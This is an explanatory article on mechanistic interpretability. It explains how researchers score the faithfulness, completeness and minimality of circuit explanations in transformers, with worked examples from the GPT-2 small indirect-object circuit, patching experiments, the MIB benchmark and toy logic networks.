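# Reporting Which Faithfulness or Completeness Test an Explanation of a Model's Behaviour Has Passed

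## Circuits, features and the experiments that test them

Mechanistic interpretability explains what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. A typical explanation attributes a behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, to a small set of internal parts. To support the claim, researchers alter the network's internal activity, measure how the behaviour changes and report a score. They often call the score *faithfulness* (roughly, whether the named parts reproduce the behaviour) or *completeness* (whether the list leaves anything out). Each term covers several tests, and the same explanation can pass one and fail another because the tests alter the network in different ways.

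### The transformer as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. At each token position it holds a vector (a long list of numbers). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens to these vectors in terms that later work has largely kept. It calls the vector at each position the *residual stream*. The stream starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary.

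Two kinds of part read from the stream and write to it. An attention head moves information between positions: it gives each earlier position a weight (it "attends" to the positions with high weights) and copies information from there to the current position. An MLP layer, short for multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately and transforms what it finds. If we leave out a rescaling step, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the stream after layer *n* is a plain sum:

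*h*ₙ = *h*₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attnₙ + MLPₙ)

Here *h*₀ is the encoding of the tokens, and Attn and MLP are the outputs of each layer's attention heads and MLP. Because these outputs are summed, each component's contribution remains a separate term in the input to every later component. We can therefore draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes and an edge from each component to every later component that receives its output. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still study, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so its graph contains 144 heads and 12 MLP layers.

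### Circuits and features

A *circuit* is a subset of these nodes and edges that, according to its discoverers, produces a given behaviour. Everything outside it is its *complement*. Barez and colleagues distinguish two lines of work. In one, researchers look for a small set of heads and MLP layers that reproduces a behaviour across a whole dataset of prompts. In the other, they trace how the model arrived at its output on a single prompt, usually with features as the nodes of the graph.

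A *feature* is a direction or learned unit in the network's activity that is supposed to stand for one concept. Researchers turned to features because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. They commonly extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a second, small network that rewrites the model's activity as a few active entries from a large dictionary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes a component as a place where computation happens and a feature as a hypothesis about a variable the model uses. The tenth head of layer 9, for example, is a component whose existence is not in doubt. Barez and colleagues warn that even if a "refusal" direction successfully steers a model towards or away from refusals, it may be only one of several structures that bear on refusing, or only part of one.

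Circuits are partly hypothetical too. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. They acknowledge that the circuit therefore depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and measures the recovery. Under this definition, a subgraph must pass a recovery test to count as a circuit.

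### The indirect-object task and the logit difference

The most studied circuit in a language model comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They asked how GPT-2 small completes sentences like this one:

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so the task is called *indirect object identification*. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled with random names, places and objects. A simple algorithm solves all of them by listing the names that have occurred (Mary, John, John), removing any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

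To tell whether an experiment has damaged the behaviour, researchers need a *behavioural metric*, a number that measures the behaviour. For this task they usually use the *logit difference*, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. If the model gives "Mary" a logit of 15 and "John" a logit of 12, the logit difference is 3. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, so "Mary" is about 20 times as probable as "John" (*e*³ ≈ 20). If a researcher then disables a component and the logits become 13 and 12.5, the difference falls to 0.5, and "Mary" is only about 1.6 times as probable as "John".

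The subtraction removes anything that raises or lowers both names' logits equally. If the damage had taken 5 off each logit, the difference would still be 3, even if the model's top prediction had become "the". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to other metrics because it ignores the parts of the model that merely establish that a name comes next. They also warn that the difference can rise because the wrong answer's logit fell, so indiscriminate damage to a model that favours the wrong name can look like an improvement.

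Across 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in the *intact model*, GPT-2 small with nothing altered. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the right name's probability averaged only 49%. A good deal of the probability therefore went to other words, which the logit difference does not measure.

### Ablation

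To find out what a component contributes, researchers use *ablation*, which replaces the component's activity with a value meant to remove its information. The crudest value is zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero has no special meaning inside the network. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant, in which case setting the head to zero disrupts more than the researcher intended.

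Wang and colleagues used *mean ablation*, which replaces a component's activity with its mean over a set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of prompts determines what is removed. In every indirect-object prompt one name occurs twice, so an average over those prompts would keep the information that some name is a duplicate, which is half the solution. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". That average keeps the grammar of the sentence and the fact that a name comes next, but contains no information about a repeated name.

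### Patching in two directions

*Activation patching* takes the replacement from one particular prompt: the researcher copies a component's activity from a run on one prompt into a run on another. This needs a pair of prompts that differ in the respect under study. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, built their pairs for the indirect-object task by changing the second occurrence of the repeated name:

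| | Prompt | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Corrupted | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John |

Suppose we always compute the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and the model scores +3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one.

To *spoil a clean run* (the literature calls this "noising"), the researcher first runs the corrupted prompt and saves the component's output. The researcher then runs the clean prompt, replacing only that component's output with the saved one and recomputing everything downstream. If the logit difference drops from +3 to +1, the clean behaviour depended on something the component was carrying.

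To *repair a corrupted run* ("denoising"), the researcher saves the output on the clean prompt and inserts it into the run on the corrupted prompt. If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and the patch raises it from −3 to 0 in the corrupted run, the patch has closed half the gap. Zhang and Nanda normalise the result by dividing the change the patch produced by the difference between the two unpatched runs: (0 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour.

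Spoiling a component in a clean run tests whether it is *necessary to maintain* the behaviour, while repairing it in a corrupted run tests whether it is *sufficient to restore* the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that neither result implies the other. In the first, component C produces the behaviour only if it receives the right signal from both A and B. Spoiling A breaks the behaviour, but repairing A in a corrupted run does not restore it, because B is still corrupted. In the second, C needs the signal from either A or B. Spoiling A has no effect, because B suffices, but repairing A alone restores the behaviour.

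The word "sufficient" also needs care here, because the output saved from a late component in a clean run already reflects what earlier components computed from the clean prompt. Inserting that output can restore the behaviour even though the late component could not have restored it from corrupted inputs.

Patching in either direction detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts above open with the same clause, which contains the same two names, and both repeat one of those names. A component that responds only to the text being English, or to some name occurring twice, behaves the same in both runs, so patching it changes nothing. If the corrupted prompt ends with "Alice gave a drink to" instead, no name repeats in it, and patching can detect the components that respond to repetition. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes to the prompt for finding out what a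 single component tracks, and broad ones, such as replacing all the names, for confirming a whole circuit.

### The 26 heads

Wang and colleagues used *path patching*, a version of patching in which the substituted activity reaches only chosen downstream components. They first looked for the heads that directly affect the logits, then for the heads that affect those heads, and so on towards the input. They ended with 26 of the 144 heads, which they grouped into seven types.

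| Head type | Heads | Role according to Wang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous token | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | Produce the same signal by another route, using what the previous-token heads recorded |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last position, pick up the signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
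| Name mover | 3 | At the last position, attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Do the same with the opposite sign, lowering the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers stop working |

The heads closely match the algorithm. Duplicate-token and induction heads find the repeated name, S-inhibition heads exclude it, and name movers output the remaining name. Some labels are looser than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues call two of the induction heads and one of the duplicate-token heads "fuzzy" because they also attend to other words. They only speculate that the negative name movers hedge the model's predictions.

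Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident when they ablated all three name movers at once to check that they had missed no copies. This should have severely impaired the model, but the logit difference fell by only about 5% because other heads, which had contributed little before, were now writing the name to the output. The researchers added the eight strongest of these that did not already belong to another type to the circuit, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, and the other four vary in what they do. It is unclear why the model has backup heads, but Wang and colleagues suspect dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

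This is the either-A-or-B case in a real model. Which heads do the copying depends on which other heads the experimenter has left running. Someone who ablated the name movers and looked only at the output would therefore conclude that they hardly matter, though they do most of the copying in the intact model.

Wang and colleagues also left every MLP layer running in these experiments. When they separately ablated all the MLP layers after the first, the model could no longer do the task. So "a circuit of 26 heads" does not mean that the heads can do the task without the MLP layers.

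### One claim, several experiments

The circuit remains a standard reference case. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) run new patching experiments on it in GPT-2 small and note that researchers have used the circuit to judge automated methods for finding circuits. But which experiment supports a claim such as "this circuit explains the behaviour"?

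*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes four ways to test a circuit. A researcher can start from a clean run and ablate everything outside the circuit, hoping the behaviour survives, or ablate the circuit, hoping the behaviour disappears. The researcher can also start from a corrupted run and insert clean activations into the circuit, hoping the behaviour returns, or insert them everywhere else, hoping it stays absent.

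In the toy circuit with the either-or connection, one explanation of the same network can pass two tests and fail two others. Suppose a paper claims that A and C are the whole circuit, and omits B. Ablating B in a clean run leaves the behaviour intact, and inserting clean activity into A in a corrupted run restores it, as the explanation predicts. But ablating A alone in a clean run also leaves the behaviour intact, because B can replace A, and inserting clean activity into B in a corrupted run restores the behaviour from outside the supposed circuit.

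Researchers also choose what value to substitute, at which token positions, and whether to alter whole components or single edges. Miller and colleagues compared the procedures in seven published works, including Wang and colleagues', and found that no two were identical. They ask authors to describe the procedure precisely. If a paper says only that its circuit explains the behaviour, or is "faithful", readers cannot tell which of these experiments the circuit passed.

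## Faithfulness: whether the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour

Researchers usually call a circuit *faithful* if the model still shows the behaviour on ordinary prompts after they ablate everything outside the circuit. To score faithfulness, they compare the circuit's output with the intact model's. They have done this in several ways, and a circuit that scores 0.9 on one measure can fail on another.

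### The 2022 definition and its 87%

Wang and colleagues write *F*(*C*) for the average logit difference after they mean-ablate the complement of circuit *C*, and *F*(*M*) for the same average in the intact model. Their faithfulness score is the gap between the two:

|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|

For the 26-head circuit, the gap is 0.46, or 13% of the model's logit difference *F*(*M*) of 3.56. Wang and colleagues conclude that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. The circuit's own average must have been about 3.10.

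The absolute value discards the direction of the gap, so a circuit that averaged 4.02 would have the same score of 0.46. Averaging before subtracting also lets errors on individual prompts cancel. If the model had logit differences of 5 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit had 1 and 5, the gap would be zero, even though the circuit was off by 4 on each prompt.

The 87% figure applies to mean ablation over prompts with three unrelated names, and other ablations give other figures. In a separate completeness test in the same paper, Wang and colleagues found a discrepancy of 3.09, which is also 87% of 3.56, but in that test a higher number means the circuit is less complete.

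### Measuring from the empty circuit

Most later work uses a ratio instead of a gap:

*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

Here *m* is the behavioural metric, usually the logit difference, and ∅ is the *empty circuit*, the model with every component ablated. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) prefer the ratio because 0 and 1 have fixed meanings. At 0 the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and at 1 it has the same logit difference as the intact model.

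The score now depends on how well the fully ablated model does. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the intact model has a logit difference of 4 and the circuit has 3:

| Logit difference of the empty circuit | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | (3 − 2) / (4 − 2) | 0.50 |
| 0 | (3 − 0) / (4 − 0) | 0.75 |
| −4 | (3 + 4) / (4 + 4) | 0.875 |

All three baselines can arise in practice. We would expect something near 0 if the substituted activity carries no information about which name repeats. If it comes from a prompt with the two names' roles swapped, the fully ablated model in effect answers that other prompt, and it prefers the wrong name about as strongly as the intact model prefers the right one. A baseline of 2 is possible if the parts that the researcher never ablates can do some of the task alone. In Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*,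 for instance, the baseline ablates only the attention heads, because only heads are candidates for the circuit. (In a real experiment, a different ablation would usually change the circuit's 3 as well.)

The choice of baseline matters when researchers use a cut-off. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), which looks for the circuits behind refusal and sycophancy, uses a corrupted run as its baseline and follows earlier work in calling a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the difference. The invented circuit passes this test with a baseline of −4 but fails with a baseline of 0.

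The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Vaidyanathan and colleagues average the logit differences over prompts and then divide, whereas *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), a study of models that take both images and text, computes the ratio for each prompt and then averages the ratios. Suppose the baseline is 0 on two prompts, and the logit differences are 4 and 1 for the model and 2 and 2 for the circuit. Averaging first gives 2/2.5 = 0.8, which puts the circuit below the model, but averaging the separate ratios of 0.5 and 2 gives 1.25, which puts it above. Prompts on which the model barely outperforms the baseline have tiny denominators, so they can dominate an average of ratios.

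### KL divergence and answer agreement

The logit difference concerns two tokens. To compare the whole prediction, researchers use the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is what Bayat Makou and colleagues mean by faithfulness. If the intact model gives token *t* the probability *p*(*t*) and the circuit gives it *q*(*t*), then

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*t*) log(*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*))

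with the sum running over the vocabulary. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit, so lower is better.

Suppose the model gives "Mary" 50%, "John" 2% and all other words 48%, while the circuit gives them 25%, 1% and 74%. In both cases "Mary" is 25 times as probable as "John", so the logit differences are equal and the circuit gets a perfect logit-difference score. The KL divergence, counting the other words as one group, is about 0.15, because the circuit shifts about a quarter of the total probability to other words. That shift is a defect if the circuit is supposed to explain the model's whole prediction, but not if it is only supposed to explain which of the two names the model predicts.

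KL divergence shows that the circuit's output differs from the model's, but not whether the circuit is better or worse at the task. It can also be tiny when the most likely answer changes. If the model gives "Mary" 30% and "John" 29%, and the circuit swaps those figures, the divergence is only about 0.0003.

*Answer agreement* is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give the same answer. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) takes the answer to be whichever candidate on a fixed list has the highest logit. For the indirect-object task, the list is just the two names. This measure doesn't account for words outside the list or for how far the top candidate's logit exceeds the others.

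Overall agreement can also be high when a circuit reproduces none of the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small prefers the right name on 99.3% of these prompts, so a circuit that always preferred the right name would agree with it 99.3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore report agreement separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. They retested the 26-head circuit under mean ablation, where its normalised faithfulness was 0.956. It agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Since there are only two candidate names, the circuit preferred the right one on the remaining 85% or so of the prompts the model got wrong. In the same comparison, circuits from three automated methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors, even though those methods had searched for circuits that match the model's full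 output distribution.

Circuits may reproduce fewer of a model's errors than its correct answers because models tend to err when two answers are nearly tied, so that any small disturbance flips the result. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing the errors with correct answers given by similar margins. Several gaps on multiple-choice questions shrank, but a gap remained for every indirect-object circuit. They also searched for what the 26-head circuit lacked. Restoring 63 more combinations of head and token position raised the share of errors it reproduced in a fresh test set from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. The original circuit seems to describe how the model reaches correct answers much better than how it makes errors.

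Terminology also varies between papers. Bayat Makou and colleagues measure a circuit's accuracy with everything else ablated and call it "sufficiency". *PAHQ* (2025), which speeds up automated circuit discovery, uses "faithfulness" for how well a method recovers the edges of the underlying circuit. This measure compares two graphs and does not involve running the circuit.

### Scores above 100%

The ratio can exceed 1. If the baseline is 0, the model's logit difference is 3 and the circuit's is 3.9, the score is 1.3, or 130%. The circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does. This can happen when the researcher has ablated components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers.

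*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* calls faithfulness above 100% overshoot and reports it unclipped. Clipping it to 100% would make a circuit that distorts the model's behaviour look like a perfect copy. For example, Zhang and colleagues applied Edge Pruning, an automated method that learns which edges it can remove, to the indirect-object task. The resulting circuits averaged 1.486 (148.6%) under mean ablation but reproduced only 11.4% of the model's errors.

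### A performance ratio and a distance

Whether an *f* of 1.3 is better or worse than 1 depends on the researcher's goal. Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two goals. Some want to find the components that help the model do the task, and others want to find every component with a measurable effect, including those that hinder it. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) therefore has two metrics. For both, the benchmark uses a method's ranking of the model's components or edges to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. It then computes *f* for each circuit and plots the scores as a curve.

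- The *circuit performance ratio* is the area under the curve, ∫ *f*(*C*ₖ) d*k*. Higher is better.
- The *circuit-model distance* is the area between the curve and the line at 1, ∫ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*. The best value is 0.

Here *k* is the share of the model's edges in the circuit and runs from 0 to 1. A method whose circuits scored 1.3 at every size would have a performance ratio of 1.3, which beats a perfect match, and a distance of 0.3. A method whose circuits scored 0.7 throughout would have the same distance but a ratio of only 0.7. (These are idealised cases, since the largest circuit is the whole model and always scores 1.)

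Random circuits get a ratio of about 0.25 and a distance of about 0.75. These numbers would result if the circuits recovered nothing up to 50% of the edges. The next and largest size is 100%, so the curve would then rise in a straight line from 0 to 1 and enclose a triangle of area 0.25. Half of each metric therefore depends on the range between the two largest circuits, though a circuit containing half the model is too large to be a useful explanation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues object to this weighting and propose a summary score that emphasizes small circuits more.

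Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, object to the distance itself. To compute it, the benchmark ranks components by the absolute size of their estimated effects. A component with a strong negative effect therefore enters the circuit early, lowers the score and increases the distance, which penalises the method that found it.

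An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose five components each add 1 to the logit difference, a sixth subtracts 2, the effects simply add up and the baseline is 0. The intact model's logit difference is then 3. One method ranks the negative component first, as its size warrants, and another misses it and ranks it last:

| Components in the circuit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
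| Score if the negative component comes first | −0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Score if the negative component comes last | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1 |

The average distance from 1 is 0.83 for the method that identified the negative component and 0.33 for the method that missed it.

Mueller and colleagues keep both metrics because they consider both goals valid. The ratio suits someone who wants to know what supports a behaviour, while the distance suits someone who wants the full algorithm, including cases where the behaviour is undesirable. If the benchmark dropped the distance, a researcher could improve their result by leaving out negative name movers that the model uses. The objection is a good argument against ranking small circuits by absolute effect, but it doesn't show that overshoot should count as success. One team in the benchmark's 2025 shared task, an open competition,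 compromised by filling a fixed proportion of each circuit with the edges that had the largest positive effects and choosing the rest by the absolute size of their effects.

### Results on the benchmark

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients performed best overall among the methods that Mueller and colleagues tested. It uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge instead of running a separate experiment for each one. On the indirect-object task, its distances were between 0.01 and 0.04 across four models, compared with roughly 0.7 for random circuits. On a harder set of science questions, its distance was 0.22. Its performance ratios ranged from 0.98 to 3.20. The highest was for Gemma-2 on the indirect-object task, where the circuits, averaged over all sizes, scored more than three times as high as the full model. The benchmark builds circuits from signed effects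 to compute the ratio and from absolute effects to compute the distance, so a method's two results describe different circuits.

Edin and colleagues then introduced a method that averaged a ratio of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for integrated gradients, though both had a distance of 0.07. In the shared task, three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that an ensemble averaging the edge scores of four methods had the best ratios, including 2.43 for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The team that reserved places for positive edges did especially well on distance, with 0.02 for the same model and task. Arad and colleagues name no clear winner because the best method appears to depend on the metric.

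### Behaviour, plausibility and internal steps

Researchers studying explanations of language models defined faithfulness before circuit researchers adopted the word. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the reasoning by which the model reached its output. They warn against using people's approval as evidence of faithfulness.

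The indirect-object circuit is highly plausible, since its heads carry out steps that a programmer might have written. But its faithfulness score of 87% would be the same if nobody had worked out what any of the heads do. One of the automated circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested has a normalised score of 0.987, but its 6,498 edges are too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

The scores above also fall short of Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, because they compare only outputs and the definition concerns the model's reasoning. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a match on a single prompt is very weak evidence that the circuit and the model run the same algorithm. Addition and multiplication, for example, both turn 2 and 2 into 4. Adding edges to a circuit can move its output further from the model's on one prompt while bringing its behaviour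 closer over all prompts. Testing on many varied prompts rules out more alternative algorithms, but two different algorithms can still agree on every prompt tested.

Researchers can check a circuit's edges directly if they already know the correct circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained a small transformer to perform the indirect-object task with a known circuit, and scored methods on how well they ranked its edges above the others (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). A version of attribution patching with integrated gradients scored 0.81. Patching each edge individually scored only 0.28, although the same procedure did well on GPT-2 small, with a distance of 0.02. The two results come from different models, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that they used too few examples when patching edges individually, so the comparison suggests but does not establish that a method can achieve a good distance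 while ranking edges badly. The correct circuit for GPT-2 small is not known, but researchers can test *mechanistic faithfulness* by altering part of the explanation and checking whether the matching change in the model has the same effects downstream.

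## Completeness and minimality: whether anything is missing or superfluous

If two components do the same job, a circuit can be faithful while including only one of them. Researchers therefore also ask whether a circuit is *complete* (nothing is missing) and *minimal* (nothing is superfluous). Wang and colleagues formally defined both terms in 2022, but other authors have since used "completeness" for quite different tests.

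### A network with four parts

A toy network from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, shows how the tests come apart. Four components, A1 to A4, perform a task. Each is on (1) or off (0), and ablating a component switches it off. Two further nodes combine them:

- B1 = A1 AND A2, which is 1 only if both are on.
- B2 = A3 OR A4, which is 1 if at least one is on.

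The output is B1 + B2, which is 2 in the intact model. Suppose the experimenter never ablates B1 or B2, and the network's other components have no effect on this task.

| Circuit | Output of the circuit alone | Output of the model without the circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1, A2, A3 | 2 | 1 |
| A1, A3, A4 | 1 | 0 |
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | 2 | 0 |

The first circuit is perfectly faithful, but removing it leaves half the model's output, because A4 keeps B2 on. Removing the second circuit eliminates the behaviour, because A2 cannot switch on B1 by itself. But the second circuit produces only half the output when run alone, since it lacks A2. Only the circuit with all four parts does well in both columns.

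### Completeness under knockout

Under Wang and colleagues' definition, a complete circuit keeps matching the model when the same damage is done to both. Let *K* be any set of components from circuit *C*. Ablating *K* leaves *C*∖*K* of the circuit and *M*∖*K* of the model. The *incompleteness score*

|*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)|

should be small for every possible *K*. As before, *F* is the average of the behavioural metric, which in the toy network is simply the output.

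When *K* = {A3}, the output of the circuit {A1, A2, A3} falls to 1, but the model's stays at 2 because A4 is still on, so the score is 1. The circuit {A1, A3, A4} falls short even when *K* is empty, because it outputs 1 and the model outputs 2. The circuit with all four parts scores 0 for every *K*.

Two choices of *K* turn this definition into simpler tests. If *K* is empty, the score is |*F*(*C*) − *F*(*M*)|, which is the faithfulness gap from the same paper. If *K* is the whole circuit, the score is |*F*(∅) − *F*(*M*∖*C*)|, which is small only if the model does no better without the circuit than with everything ablated.

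Intermediate choices of *K* can reveal gaps that both of these miss. Suppose a different network computes P AND (Q OR R), and someone proposes the circuit {P, Q}. The circuit works alone, and removing it from the model abolishes the behaviour because R can do nothing without P. But when *K* = {Q} is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still produces the behaviour through R.

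Testing every *K* is impractical because a circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million. Wang and colleagues therefore tried random subsets, whole types of head, and a greedy search that added one node at a time to *K* to maximize the incompleteness score. Their circuit looked complete on the first two kinds of subset, and only the greedy search exposed large gaps. A low incompleteness score therefore means little unless researchers report how they chose the subsets.

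### Completeness by removal

Because a small sample of subsets can be misleading, Chen and colleagues follow other researchers in removing the whole circuit at once and measuring what is left of the behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) expresses the result as a ratio:

completeness(*C*) = (*m*(*M*∖*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

This is the normalised faithfulness formula with *M*∖*C*, the model without the circuit, in place of *C*. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. In the toy network, {A1, A2, A3} has a completeness of 0.5 and {A1, A3, A4} has the ideal value of 0. A high "completeness" is therefore bad news on this scale, but other papers use the opposite one:

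| Source | Name of the score | What it measures after removal | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* | Completeness | Share of the behaviour that remains | 0 |
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) | 1 − completeness | Share of the behaviour lost | 100% |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Completeness (necessity) | Loss of task accuracy | 1 |
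| Barez and colleagues | Necessity | Share of the metric lost, with no baseline subtracted | 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Completeness | KL divergence from the intact model | High, with no fixed maximum |

Bayat Makou and colleagues, for example, report a completeness of 0.998 for circuits whose removal left the model with 0.44% accuracy. On the scale in the first row, 0.998 would mean that removing the circuit had almost no effect.

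Removal tests are also fairly easy to do well on, because almost any serious enough damage will abolish a behaviour. The vision-transformer paper tested both random and selected circuits in three image models. The random circuits of features scored between 78% and 90% on one minus completeness, averaged over circuit sizes, though their faithfulness was only 27% to 30%. The best circuits scored above 99%, but a score of 85% would have been unremarkable. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the damage with that from ablating the same number of random components.

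A removal test can also favour parts the model needs for nearly everything. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the indirect-object task well after they ablated any single MLP layer except the first. A "circuit" containing only that first layer might therefore pass a removal test, though it would not explain how the model chooses between two names.

The result also depends on the method used to find the circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports an average necessity of 0.56 for circuits found by edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, but only 0.11 for circuits found by another attribution method, RelP. Both averages are for circuits containing the top 10% of components, tested with zero ablation. Mean ablation changed the averages only slightly, to 0.59 and 0.14.

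### Other tests with the same name

Researchers who attribute a prediction to parts of the input, such as words or pixels, use "completeness" for an accounting rule. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state it as follows. Each input feature *i* receives a score *φ*ᵢ, and the scores must add up to the difference between the output on the actual input *x* and the output on a reference input *x*′:

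Σ *φ*ᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)

The rule is also called "efficiency" or "local accuracy". If we treat A1 to A4 as inputs and use "all off" as the reference, the scores must add up to 2. One standard method, the Shapley value, switches the inputs on one at a time and averages each input's contribution over all possible orders. In the AND pair, the credit goes to whichever input comes second, and in the OR pair to whichever comes first, so every input gets 0.5. But the rule only constrains the total, so a method that gave A1 a score of 2 and the others 0 would also satisfy it.

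The scores also depend on the reference. Sarpong and Commey take the function *x*₁*x*₂ at the point (1, 1), where it behaves like the AND pair. Integrated gradients adds up the function's gradient along a straight line from the reference to the input. If the reference is (0, 0), each feature gets ½. If the reference is (1, 0), only the second feature changes along the line, so the scores are 0 and 1. Both sets of scores are complete in this sense.

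*From Approximation to Emergence* uses "completeness test" for an experiment that most circuit researchers would call a faithfulness test. The experiment replaces everything outside the explanation with baseline values and checks whether the behaviour survives. The circuit {A1, A2, A3} would pass this test, even though A4 is missing.

In Barez and colleagues' survey, completeness is how much of the behaviour the identified parts account for. One of their measures is *behavioural coverage*, the share of prompts on which ablating those parts changes the metric by at least a chosen threshold. If the threshold were 1, {A1, A2, A3} would have full coverage, even though removing it leaves half the output.

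### Why automated methods miss branches

Chen and colleagues trace much of the incompleteness in published circuits to OR gates. They describe a circuit as a combination of AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates, in which the inputs contribute independently (as B1 and B2 do to the output). In their analysis, the smallest faithful circuit needs every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge from each OR gate. For the smallest circuit that passes the removal test, the AND and OR requirements are swapped. These are the first two circuits in the toy example.

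The direction of patching matters for the same reason. Suppose a researcher alters one part at a time, either spoiling it in a clean run or repairing it in a corrupted run in which all four parts are off:

| Part altered | Output after spoiling it (starts at 2) | Output after repairing it (starts at 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 1 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | 0 |
| A3 | 2 | 1 |
| A4 | 2 | 1 |

Spoiling a clean run misses the OR branches, and repairing a spoiled run misses the AND branches, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuits. According to Chen and colleagues, most circuit-discovery methods only spoil clean runs.

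Some of these methods recover only one OR branch. ACDC, for instance, goes through the edges in sequence and permanently ablates any that make little difference, so it discards whichever of A3 and A4 it reaches first and then has to keep the other. Edge Pruning also keeps only one branch, because the second makes the circuit larger without making it more faithful. Which branch it keeps depends on the method's starting values.

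Gradient-based methods can miss both branches of an OR gate. Chen and colleagues built a small transformer with two heads that each output 1, and combined them in an OR gate, 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where *x* is the sum of the heads' outputs and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. With both heads on, *x* is 2 and the function is flat, so the gradient is zero and both heads seem irrelevant. In the four-part network, missing both branches would leave the circuit {A1, A2}, which outputs only 1 and so is not even faithful.

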